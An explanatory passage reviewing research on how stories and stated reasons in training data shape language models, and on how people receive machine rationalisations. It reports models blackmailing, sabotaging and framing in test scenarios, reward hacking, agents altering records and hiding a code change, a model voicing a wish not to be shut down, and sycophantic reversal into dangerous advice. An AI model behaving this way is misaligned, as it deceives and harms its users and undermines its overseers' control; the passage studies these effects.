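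This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn from what a story implies. It also makes training stories harder to write, because writers have to check more than the dialogue. If a helper comforts a grieving friend in exactly the right words while glancing at the clock, a model could learn the impatience along with the words.

### Which characters the assistant copies

*Story Imprinting* tested whether every character in a model's training stories influences the assistant equally. If so, a model trained on ordinary fiction would pick up a jumble of habits. The experiment used pairs of rival characters. When someone tells them not to do something, the helpful characters start talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. Half the stories feature one type and half the other. Since nothing connects helpfulness with bees, a model that brings up bees in a chat must have got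 the habit from the helpful characters. The paper also repeated the experiment with the bees and crows swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn.

The assistant copied the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The gap was smaller, about 30% versus 20%, when the other characters were polite people who asked for help instead of giving it. The paper calls the assistant's copying of characters who resemble it the affinity effect.

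However, the model had learned both habits. When the researchers told it to be dismissive, it mostly switched to the dismissive characters' habit. Changing the assistant's persona could therefore bring out behaviour that tests of the normal persona had hardly detected.

Some of the resemblances are less obvious. The researchers gave otherwise identical helpers a mug or sweatshirt from either an elite university or a less prestigious one. GPT-4.1 copied the elite group's habits 50% of the time and the other group's 22% of the time. In another version, characters argued over whether to prioritise future generations or people alive today. The model favoured future generations in 55% of its free-form answers when the elite characters did, and in 21% when the elite characters favoured people alive today.

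The results were less clear on a second measure, in which the model chose between charities. Training on the debates made the model much more likely to choose the future-focused charity even when the universities were assigned at random (69%, compared with 16% without training). Giving the future-focused view to the elite characters raised the figure only to 72%.

This implies that when stories teach norms, it matters who demonstrates the good behaviour. A kind robot who sails down the Mississippi with Huckleberry Finn may be too unlike a chat assistant to influence one much. That could be another reason Tice and colleagues' fiction had so little effect, though nobody has tested it.

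The results also raise a problem for the Persona Selection Model, the theory that a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining and that later training selects one of them as the assistant. Under this theory, further training on strange behaviour is evidence about which character the assistant is. But a story about two people in an office is not evidence about the assistant. It is also hard to think of a character from pretraining who would discuss bees in response to "don't".

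*Story Imprinting* offers a different account. A story in which a character is insulted puts the model in a certain internal state, and training teaches it what tends to follow. A user's insult in a chat puts the model in a similar state, so a similar response follows. The more the assistant has in common with the character, the more similar the two states are. This explains the affinity effect fairly well, but the similarity is inferred from behaviour, not from measurements of the internal states.

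### Where the blackmail might have come from

These experiments allow a more careful comparison of three explanations for the blackmail. The model might have imitated evil AIs from science fiction, as Anthropic claims. It might have imitated people, since fiction is full of blackmail, and a story that introduces an affair and a threatened dismissal in the same inbox makes blackmail an obvious next step. Or later training might have given the model some drive to gain power or protect itself, and it used blackmail as a means to that end.

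Stories about good AI reduced the behaviour, but that kind of success often reveals little about the cause. The stories might have corrected an expectation learned from science fiction, but they might equally have overridden a habit learned from stories about people or a drive from later training.

The experiments by Tice and colleagues give the science-fiction explanation its strongest support, because they changed the text about AI in the pretraining data and measured the effect. Removing that text lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. But the filter removed ordinary discussion of AI as well as text about evil robots, so this result can't show that the text about evil robots caused the misaligned choices. When the researchers added billions of tokens about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining, the rate rose by only 6 points on one set of questions and not at all on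 the other.

*Story Imprinting* makes the second explanation more credible by showing that an assistant can pick up harmful behaviour from human characters. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about people. The paper also cites earlier work that identified the training documents that most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of them was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

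*The Moltbook Files* (2026) also suggests caution in blaming text about AI in particular for bad behaviour in models. It fine-tuned models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and their alignment scores fell. Fine-tuning on the same amount of text from Reddit lowered the scores to a similar extent. Without this comparison, the models might have seemed to be learning bad behaviour from other AIs.

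The third explanation is hard to rule out. Kutasov and colleagues argue against it partly because a model's alignment improved during reinforcement learning, even without any special documents. But those runs used only tasks designed to make the model harmless, so they can't show what reinforcement learning on coding or other skills might have done, where a harmful side effect would be most likely.

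A more decisive experiment would be to train several versions of a model, one without evil AIs in its pretraining text, one without human blackmailers and one with both, and test each in the Summit Bridge scenario. This would be expensive, because a model needs to be fairly capable to handle an inbox, and Tice and colleagues' models were too small to do so.

### How well the effects last

Developers keep training a model long after pretraining, so an effect that fades quickly would be of little use. The evidence that such effects last is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution survived reinforcement learning, and that the models trained on them stayed ahead. Those runs also rewarded harmlessness, so they tested whether the benefits survive training that pushes in the same direction.

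Further training on something unrelated may be a harder test. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that associated AI with compassion for animals. The documents were mostly imitation institutional reports, not stories. The model scored 77% on questions about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following.

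The amount of training may explain the different results. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens of documents, while Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many and still lost over a third of the effect. The 77% comparison is also slightly uneven, because the question-and-answer model was trained on only about 0.2 million tokens.

*Story Imprinting* found something similar when it mixed stories with other text. Simple habits survived when the stories were mixed with ordinary chats, but the affinity effect was much weaker in a base model when the mixture resembled pretraining data. So it is uncertain how much a hundred bad advisers would affect a model trained on the billions of documents in a real training set.

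Good documents also offer little protection against later training that rewards bad behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. Models that learn to do this can start misbehaving in unrelated situations. The researchers trained a model on documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good character, hoping to stop the misbehaviour from spreading. The model stated this belief, even under hostile questioning, but still misbehaved more widely. Giving it the same message in its instructions during training worked much better.

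Tice and colleagues likewise found that their documents did not stop bad behaviour from spreading after narrow training on unsafe examples. Kutasov and colleagues did not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking. A model can apparently learn from documents how a good AI behaves and then learn from its rewards to behave differently. Similarly, the agents in Pharmacy World bought the drug only while buying earned more reward than stealing.

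No independent replication of Anthropic's story experiments seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other laboratories may get different results, because the methods depend on Anthropic's models, training data and constitution.

### Test scenarios and ordinary work

Comparing copies of a model gives good evidence about cause, but only for the behaviour the researchers measured. Tice and colleagues measured which of two lettered options a model chose, and choosing the honest option didn't require it to give anything up. They acknowledge that these choices reflect the model's leanings more than its ability or willingness to act on them.

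The blackmail scenario involves actions, but the fallback hypothesis gives a reason to doubt how far the results extend. If the model treats the prompt as the opening of a thriller, the test partly measures how it continues thrillers. Stories about noble AIs could change those continuations without changing how the model handles routine messages in a real inbox. A model that never blackmails anyone in a thriller might still delete an inconvenient invoice in routine work without telling anyone.

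Low scores can also be misleading when the training resembles the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on close imitations of their scenarios reduced misconduct in those scenarios but did not improve the model's results on a broader assessment. Their stories avoided the test subjects, which makes the improvement from the stories more convincing. They also used models pretrained before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the models could not have learned about them in pretraining.

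The conversations in *Story Imprinting* were more like everyday use, but AI models played the users and judged the advice. When the researchers repeated the sabotage experiment with Kimi-K2.6, the judge found harmful advice even from the version given only harmless stories. In the transcripts the researchers read, the model had first given safe advice, then treated the user's insult as a rejection of that advice and reversed it to please the user. The resulting advice was as dangerous as sabotage, but it came from the model being too agreeable, which more stories about patient, accommodating helpers might make worse.

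## Studies of how people receive machine rationalisations

An agent that behaves well can still puzzle the people who work with it. If a delivery robot stops halfway across a road, its owner will want to know why. Ehsan and colleagues tried to answer such questions with remarks like those a human player might make, and tested them on people in 2017 and 2019.

### How the Frogger generator works

In Frogger, a frog crosses a busy road and then must jump between floating logs to cross a river. It can move up, down, left or right, or stay still. The system combines an agent that learns to play by reinforcement learning with a separate network that turns moves into remarks. Developers at the time used the same kind of network to translate between languages.

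To get training material, Ehsan and colleagues had 12 people play the game while thinking aloud. The players uploaded their videos to a transcription service and matched their remarks to their moves, producing 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for any situation in the game. They trained the network on the grammar's sentences so that each move would have a known right answer.

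Suppose the frog is on the road, with cars to its left and directly in front. The system would produce a remark as follows:

1. The agent has estimated the future reward for each move, say 6 for moving right, 4 for staying still and −9 for moving up. It moves right because 6 is the highest.
2. The translation network receives the layout of the board before the move, the move itself and the layout afterwards.
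3. The first half of the network, the encoder, reads this information as a string of symbols and condenses it into a list of numbers.
4. The second half, the decoder, turns the list into a sentence, one word at a time. For a move like this, a later version of the network produced a remark that there were cars to the left and in front, so the frog had to go right to avoid them.

The translation network never receives the agent's estimates of 6, 4 and −9, so a broken agent that always moved right would get the same remark in this position. The remark could still be roughly true, as moving up probably has a low estimate because cars hit the frog there during training, but the method does not ensure that the remark is faithful.

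### Accuracy and satisfaction in 2017

Ehsan and colleagues first tested whether the remarks suited the situation. They used three maps with different amounts of traffic and logs, and kept a fifth of the examples out of training. For each held-out example, they found the grammar sentence most similar to the network's remark, and counted the remark as correct if that sentence came from the right rule.

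| Share of the map filled with cars or logs | Translation network | Always using the commonest rule | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 77.7% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 50% | 68.7% | 20.4% | 0% |
| 75% | 80.0% | 17.8% | 0% |

The network had clearly learned which remarks suit which situations. But the right answers came from the researchers' grammar, so a score of 80% means that the network's remarks usually matched the grammar's. The test did not compare them with the agent's reasons for moving.

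The second test was about satisfaction. The researchers asked 53 people to imagine living in a protective dome and relying on robots to fetch their food across a dangerous landscape. The task was the game Frogger with new graphics. Participants watched three robots make identical moves, succeeding in some videos and failing in others. One robot gave rationalisations, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed the agent's numbers.

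The rationalising robot received the most first places, the announcing robot the most second places and the numerical robot the most third places. People who liked the rationalising robot said that it explained what it was doing and why, and that it had a personality. One said it felt like "a friend rather than a robot". Some who preferred the announcing robot complained that the rationalising robot talked too much.

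Because the robots moved identically, the preference must have come from how they expressed themselves. But the alternatives were weak, since the announcing robot gave no reasons and most people can't do much with a list of numbers. None of the robots gave a true account in plain language, such as "In practice I got hit less often when I went right from here." The result therefore shows that people like to hear a reason, but not whether they prefer a made-up reason to a real one.

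### Narrow and whole-board rationales in 2019

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the grammar's sentences with remarks from real players. They had 60 people play a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each move and turned on the microphone. Software transcribed what the players said, and the players could correct the transcripts, which yielded more than 2,000 remarks.

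The researchers used them to train two versions of the network. The narrow version received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, which is about as much as an agent needs to learn the game. The other received the whole board, but the researchers also scrambled about a fifth of the squares in its training data, so the versions differed in more than how much of the board they received.

| Move | Reason from the narrow version | Reason from the whole-board version |
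|---|---|---|
| Right | There were cars to the left and in front | Being nearer the centre leaves more time to react |
| Up | The path ahead was clear | The truck would not hit the frog there |
| Left | To jump onto the next log | The logs above might not arrive in time |
| Down | To avoid falling off | The middle log would not arrive in time, and the logs have to line up |

In the first study, 128 people watched five moves and read three rationales for each. One came from the network, one was the human remark the researchers judged best, and one was a random human remark. Half the participants saw rationales from the narrow version and half from the whole-board version. They rated each rationale from 1 to 5 on four dimensions and explained their ratings.

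| Dimension | What participants rated | What influenced their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Whether it made them confident in the character's ability | Awareness of danger and planning ahead |
| Human-likeness | Whether a human seemed to have written it | Errors and planning, which some people thought human and others thought machine-like |
| Adequate justification | Whether it justified the move | Relevance to the frog's surroundings |
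| Understandability | Whether it helped them understand the move | Relevance, and whether they would have given the same reason |

Both versions scored higher than the random remarks on all four dimensions, but lower than the best human remarks. A random remark is easy to beat, since it might be about logs when the frog is on the road. The whole-board version came closer to the human remarks because people rated those same remarks lower when they appeared beside its rationales.

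In the second study, 65 people compared the two versions. They preferred the whole-board version by 48 to 15 when asked which made them more confident in the agent. The margin was 46 to 17 for a robot that had just made a mistake, and 45 to 18 for one that had done something unexpected. Most thought the whole-board version showed more planning and gave them a better idea of what the robot was thinking. A minority preferred short rationales, because they thought it would be easier to find a mistake one step at a time.

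Some participants wanted the extra detail to help them make repairs. One said that after a failure they could "fix a problem within that reasoning". But the agent didn't use the reasoning in the rationale to choose its move. If a rationale mentions a log that wouldn't arrive in time, the owner might try to improve the agent's timing, even though the agent couldn't see the log.

The moves in these studies came from human players, so people who praised the agent's foresight were responding to rationales that a translation network had generated for a human's moves. This was a reasonable way to compare styles of rationale, but it means the studies can't show whether the rationales gave anyone insight into an agent.

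The confusion can also make an agent look worse than it is. One participant reported very low confidence because some rationales, including one from the narrow version, mentioned things that weren't there or got the order of events wrong. With a real agent, such a mistake could come entirely from the translation network, and the agent might have moved well.

### Misplaced faith in numbers

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, showed the three kinds of robot to people with and without a background in AI. Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numerical robot, although nobody had told them what its numbers meant or which number belonged to which move.

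In *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), Ehsan and Riedl discuss why people saw the numerical robot as intelligent. People with a background in AI found it the hardest to understand but rated it as more intelligent because they associated mathematics with logical thinking. Many expected to be able to act on the numbers later. People without that background thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand the numbers.

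Ehsan and Riedl call this an explainability pitfall, an unintended harmful effect of an explanation. They distinguish pitfalls from dark patterns, which are meant to trick people, but point out that a pitfall can become a dark pattern. For example, a company that learned that numbers impress its customers could add numbers to its explanations for that reason.

The numbers did determine the robot's moves, so accurate information was not enough to prevent misplaced trust. Rationalisations could also cause misplaced trust by sounding friendly. Ehsan and Riedl propose explanations that make people stop and think, for example by having them consider what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. They also suggest training designers and users to recognise pitfalls.

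### Whether explanations improve decisions

Feeling more confident is useful only if the confidence is justified. To find out whether it is, researchers need tasks with right answers and an AI system that is sometimes wrong. Several recent experiments have used this setup with explanations written by language models.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional assistant. To produce explanations for these answers, the researchers told ChatGPT which answer was supposedly correct and asked it why. The explanations were therefore rationalisations of answers chosen in advance, some of which were wrong.

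| What the assistant provided | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. When no sources were given, people rated the quality of the justification at about 5.5 out of 7, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the answer was wrong, an explanation reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

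Links to sources and contradictions in the explanation did more to help people reject wrong answers. For example, one explanation contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that put the share at about half.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles made people's decisions meaningfully more accurate.

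People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than without one. In an analysis not planned in advance, much of the increase with explanations came from cases in which the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, but they slowed people down.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) is the closest parallel to the Frogger studies. Its 125 participants saw problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Some participants also saw R1's written reasoning, while others saw a justification that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards.

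In 83% of cases, participants said that V3's justifications helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning. Yet V3 had not produced the answer, though R1's reasoning may not be faithful either. As with Frogger, people felt they had gained insight into one system from explanations written by another.

The effect on people's decisions is less certain. The justifications raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 74%, and of wrong answers from 54% to 58%. R1's own reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by a similar amount but left acceptance of wrong answers at 54%. People accepted the fewest wrong answers, 47%, when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. Each figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so the differences for wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

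Explanations can also help people make better decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task. In one study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

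The results were quite different on logic questions taken from the American law school admission test. People who saw an explanation from ChatGPT answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer and 55.5% for those who saw an expert's explanation. People who saw ChatGPT's explanations also did better than ChatGPT, which was right 60% of the time. They corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answer. Each group had just 20 people, but the difference in accuracy is large. *LLM4Trust* (2026), a study of a different task with 20 volunteers, also found that explanations improved accuracy and confidence.

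The results may be mixed because some explanations are easier to check than others. A reader can compare each step of a logical argument with the question. A description of a visual pattern is harder to check, and nobody can check a prediction about a stranger's exam by reading a fluent paragraph about their study habits. If this is right, a rationalisation can help people judge an answer even when it inaccurately describes how the machine reached that answer, as long as they can test the argument.

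### Quick explanations for non-experts

This is also the best defence of the Frogger generator. Someone working with a search-and-rescue robot may have only a few seconds to find out why it has stopped. A rationale such as "I'm waiting for a gap in the boulders" takes no expertise to understand, and the person can look to see whether there are boulders. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that a robot could give short rationales for routine moves and more detailed ones after a failure.

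The first half of that suggestion is more convincing than the second. After a failure, people usually want to know the cause so they can prevent another one, and a more detailed rationalisation is no more likely to include the real cause. The extra detail may even make a wrong diagnosis more believable.

By 2019, Ehsan and colleagues preferred the term "rationale generation", partly because "rationalisation" can suggest making excuses. The new name doesn't stop a system from giving a sensible reason for a senseless move. For instance, a robot that turned left because of a jammed wheel might explain that it was avoiding a boulder that happened to be on its right.

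### What ratings measure

The ratings in the Frogger studies are good evidence of what people want to hear. That matters to designers of robots for the public, since people may refuse to use a robot they find baffling or unpleasant. The ratings are also evidence of common sense, like the shoppers' reasons for choosing stockings. But they came from single sessions, and Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rationalisations' appeal may have been novelty.

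Rationales can make people more satisfied without improving their understanding. Participants in the 2019 study rated whether a rationale had helped them understand a move, but the researchers did not test whether it had. They could have paused the video and asked people to predict the next move. If people who had read the rationales did no better than people who had watched without them, the readers' feeling of understanding would have been mistaken.

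In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues proposed adding more and more errors to the rationalisations to find out when people would lose confidence. The low ratings for random remarks in 2019 suggest that people notice when a reason doesn't fit what they can see. But the robot with the jammed wheel would probably get good ratings, because its reason fits the scene and the video doesn't show the wheel.

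## Experiments that train models on stated reasons

In these experiments, a person or a model writes down why an answer or action is right, and the same model or another one learns from the text. The writer often knows the answer in advance, so many of these reasons are rationalisations. Researchers test whether the reasons help by comparing models trained with and without them.

### Human explanations for common-sense questions

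In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected explanations for the answers in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They showed online workers each question with the right answer marked and asked why it was the best choice. One question was why people couldn't understand a man after he got drunk, and the options were lower standards, slurred speech and falling down. A worker explained that drunk people have difficulty speaking.

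The researchers fine-tuned GPT, an early OpenAI language model, to write an explanation from the question and the options, without being given the correct answer. They then trained BERT to choose an option given the explanation. During testing, the explanations were written by GPT rather than by people.

| What BERT received | First version of the test (3 options) | Second version (5 options) |
|---|---|---|
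| No explanations | 63.8% | 56.7% |
| Human explanations, in training only | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT's explanations, in training and testing | 72.6% | 55.7% |

GPT's explanations raised BERT's accuracy by almost nine points on the first version and lowered it by one point on the second. The paper's headline gain of 10 points comes from the first version's separate test questions, on which the full system scored 64.7% and the best published model 54.8%. That model was not BERT, so the 10 points partly reflect a change of model.

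The second version had more options but worse explanations. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of such datasets, reports that "rivers flow trough valleys" appears 529 times in it and "health complications" 134 times, because some workers pasted the same text into question after question. For example, "health complications" is the stated reason for filling a printer with ink. Another 522 entries are variants of "this word is the most relevant". Together these make up more than a tenth of the collection. Rajani and colleagues' results can't show whether the extra options or the bad explanations cancelled the gain. They noticed that GPT's explanation often contained the right answer but BERT still chose another.

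Many human explanations also contain the correct answer, including 58% of those in the dataset's first version. When BERT received human explanations during the test as well, it scored 89.8%, and it scored 84.5% with the explanations but not the question. Explanations also helped when they didn't name the answer. With only those that shared no word with any option, BERT scored 67.6%, compared with 63.8% without explanations. When the researchers rewrote the explanations for 50 questions to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, so BERT was using what the explanations said.

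*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) compares the workers' explanations with ECQA, a later collection of better explanations for the same questions. The workers' explanations mostly just combine the question with the answer, while ECQA's add knowledge that helps to answer the question and address the wrong options. But every ECQA explanation begins with the right option, so a model could learn to pick whichever option the explanation mentions first unless someone shuffles the sentences.

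### STaR and its rationalisation step

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, avoided paying people by having a model write its own rationales. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with right answers, and about ten questions with rationales to use as examples. It works as follows:

1. Show the model the examples and then a new question. The model writes a rationale followed by an answer. Do this for every question in the training set.
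2. Keep each rationale that led to the right answer and discard the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, show it the question again with the right answer marked, and ask for a rationale that leads there. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalisation.
4. Keep these rationales if they end in the right answer, and delete the mark, so that the model seems to have found the answer unaided.
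5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept.
6. Repeat from step 1 with the newly trained model until accuracy stops improving.

One of their questions is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The options are mouth, grocery cart, supermarket, fruit basket and fruit market. If the model writes that grapes are fruit and fruit belongs in a basket, and answers "fruit basket", the program discards this attempt in step 2. In step 3 the model sees "grocery cart" marked as correct. It might then write, as in the paper's example, that the answer should be where people place groceries before checking out, and that a cart makes the most sense for holding them. The program removes the mark and adds the question, rationale and answer to the training set. This gives the model practice with the kind of fact that Charniak wrote by hand into his frame for shopping carts.

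Zelikman and colleagues tried the method on the five-option version of CommonsenseQA with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Training questions used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, examples in the prompt only | 36.6% | almost none |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 100% |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5% | 86.7% |
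| GPT-3 (30 times larger), fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0% | 100% |

Learning to write rationales helped a good deal, since STaR beat fine-tuning on answers alone while using fewer of the training questions. Rationalisation raised accuracy by another 3.7 percentage points, or about 45 of the 1,221 test questions. The model trained with rationalisation also saw more questions, including harder ones, so part of this improvement may come from the extra questions rather than from reasoning backwards.

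Rationalisation helped less with school maths problems, where accuracy was 10.1% without it and 10.7% with it. Only 0.5% of the problems used for training were added through rationalisation, presumably because GPT-J could seldom write working that led to the answer, even when given the answer. By contrast, one round of training that included rationalisation raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%.

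STaR resembles Cushman's account of how people rationalise, in which they make up a reason for what they did and can then use it in later reasoning. The main weakness of that account is that the original behaviour may have been foolish. STaR avoids this because the researchers supply answers they believe to be right.

### Bad rationales for right answers

STaR's filter checks only the answer, not the rationale. A model that guesses among five options will be right 20% of the time, and the rationales it wrote before those correct guesses go into the training set.

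By a rough calculation, about 43% of the rationales kept in the first round could belong to lucky guesses. GPT-J began at 36.6% accuracy, which is what it would score if it knew the answers to about 21% of the questions and guessed on the other 79%, getting about 16% of all the questions right by luck. At 72.5% accuracy, the share of kept rationales that belong to lucky guesses would fall to just under 10%. The method can recover from a poor first round because each round writes a new training set and retrains the original model, so early rationales aren't carried forward. On yes-or-no questions, half the guesses would be right and their rationales would be kept, which Zelikman and colleagues name as an unsolved problem.

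The filter is even weaker for rationalisation, because the model has already been told the answer and only has to repeat it. The paper lists rationales of several bad kinds, all attached to right answers:

- Asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs, and therefore the answer is a tree.
- Asked what someone might get from learning about science, it wrote that learning about science would increase knowledge, which only restates the answer.
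- Asked where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France, it explained that people wait for flights at airports, and therefore the answer is "train station". This came from a model that had seen marked answers during training and had learned to copy them.

In the last case the rationale is fine but the official answer is doubtful. When a question's official answer is wrong or arbitrary, the model has to invent a reason for it.

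Twenty online workers ranked rationales for questions the model had answered correctly, and they were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to the human ones. But the human ones came from Rajani and colleagues' collection of crowdsourced explanations, so Zelikman and colleagues sensibly treat this as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people.

It isn't clear how much harm bad rationales do. Zelikman and colleagues made the model's output more random to get more right answers, but this also let more bad reasoning into the training data, and the trained models did worse. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models from scratch on problems with step-by-step working from a formal solver, and others on working that had nothing to do with the problem. Both kinds did much better than models trained on solutions alone,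 and the models given irrelevant working did better on unfamiliar problems than those given the solver's working.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) found something similar when fine-tuning existing models to answer questions. Training on wrong working paired with right answers gave the highest accuracy on one dataset and made little difference on two others. The paper suggests the models learn the layout of the working and ignore its meaning. According to *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), training on the working that people found easiest to follow did not give comparable accuracy.

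*Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) seems to contradict this, since models trained on correct reasoning did far better on questions about social bias than models trained on incorrect reasoning. But the incorrect reasoning also led to wrong answers, so the comparison can't show whether the reasoning or the answers made the difference.

If writing meaningless intermediate steps can raise a model's score, a higher score after training on rationales doesn't show that the model learned the common sense in them. It might instead have learned that its answers improve when it writes a few sentences first.

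### Refusals and advice in "Teaching Claude Why"

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used stated reasons to train a model's conduct. In addition to the stories about well-behaved AI, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant doing the right thing. They then measured its average misalignment rate over the same three scenarios of blackmail, sabotage and framing.

The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios much like the tests, each offering the assistant an unethical way to reach its goal, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined. Next, they added an instruction while generating the responses, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed it before training, just as STaR removes the mark that identifies the correct answer, so the training data contained responses that reflected the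 instruction without the instruction itself.

In their last dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant. The user asks for advice on achieving a reasonable goal when breaking a rule or avoiding oversight would help. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act without human approval more often, because attackers are exploiting the delay. Claude declines to name a new threshold. It asks what went wrong when an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to make approval faster.

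| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of these datasets | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of refusals, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without revising the users' questions | not given | 2% |
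| Advice, without rewriting the final answers | not given | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times its size, even though the advice looked much less like the tests. It also gave the best result on the broader assessment, where training on the imitation scenarios had not improved scores.

The "reasoning" here is the explanation that the assistant gives the user. The researchers turned off extended thinking, the private reasoning a model can write before it answers, in all of this data. The experiment therefore tests whether a model behaves better after learning to explain itself well. It does not show whether such explanations accurately describe what drives the model's choices.

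Kutasov and colleagues conclude that "the reasons matter more than the actions". The difference between 15% and 3% supports this, because the assistant declined in both datasets. But the plainer refusals also included reasons. In one, an AI that inspects ships' propellers refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. The experiment therefore compares less ethical reasoning with more. The added instructions also asked for qualities such as openness and deference to human decisions, which might help on their own.

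The result for the rewriting step fits the slogan less well. In this step, Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it to match more closely. Without it, training on the advice was barely better than no training. The first drafts came from a model already instructed to follow the constitution and presumably gave some reasons, so including a reason was apparently not enough.

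The low rates also apply only to the three scenarios. In later simulations of ordinary deployment, Anthropic found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

### Reasons, better data or longer answers

Answers with more reasoning are usually longer, so they give a model more text to learn from. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of their measurements with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results. The datasets then had the same number of examples but not the same amount of text, so their own data can't rule out that the extra text explains the results.

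Other experiments make length an unlikely explanation. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the refusals used in safety training into a stock apology ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason for refusing. They trained models on different parts, then asked the models harmful questions and harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

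| Refusals in the training data | Harmful questions answered (two tests) | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Apology and reason | 2%, 2% | 40% |
| Apology only | 3%, 2% | 46% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 65% |
| Generic reason | 3%, 2% | 63% |
| Reason specific to the request | 4%, 5% | 75% |

Training on the longest refusals, which included both an apology and a reason, led to the worst judgement about harmless questions. The gap remained in a separate check on length. The last two rows are the best evidence that content matters, because the texts differ only in whether they name the act, as in "counterfeiting money is illegal" against "this kind of behavior is illegal". Training on the specific reasons improved judgement but also let slightly more harmful requests through.

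*Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) reports a small experiment that controlled for the amount of training text. Before training, a model found the option that was good for people, the environment and AI alike in 22 of 40 scenarios. It found that option in 33 after training on long, carefully reasoned decisions about the shared welfare of all three, but in only 17 after training on the same amount of equally careful writing about other subjects. Careful writing alone gave the model no advantage, though the experiment used only one model and trained it once on each text.

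Scorers might also favour longer answers regardless of their quality. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found no sign of this in 998 refusals, where long explanatory refusals and short fixed ones got the same average harmfulness score. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), models trained to reason from written principles gave final answers about twice as long as those from models only prompted to do so, but they kept their advantage when compared only on answers of similar length. A model in *Logic-RL* (2025) reasoned better after reinforcement learning even though its responses became slightly shorter.

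de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested Anthropic's claim on a much simpler habit. They trained a small model on maths solutions that put the final answer in a box, then counted how often it boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas.

| Sentence added to each training answer | Non-maths answers boxed |
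|---|---|
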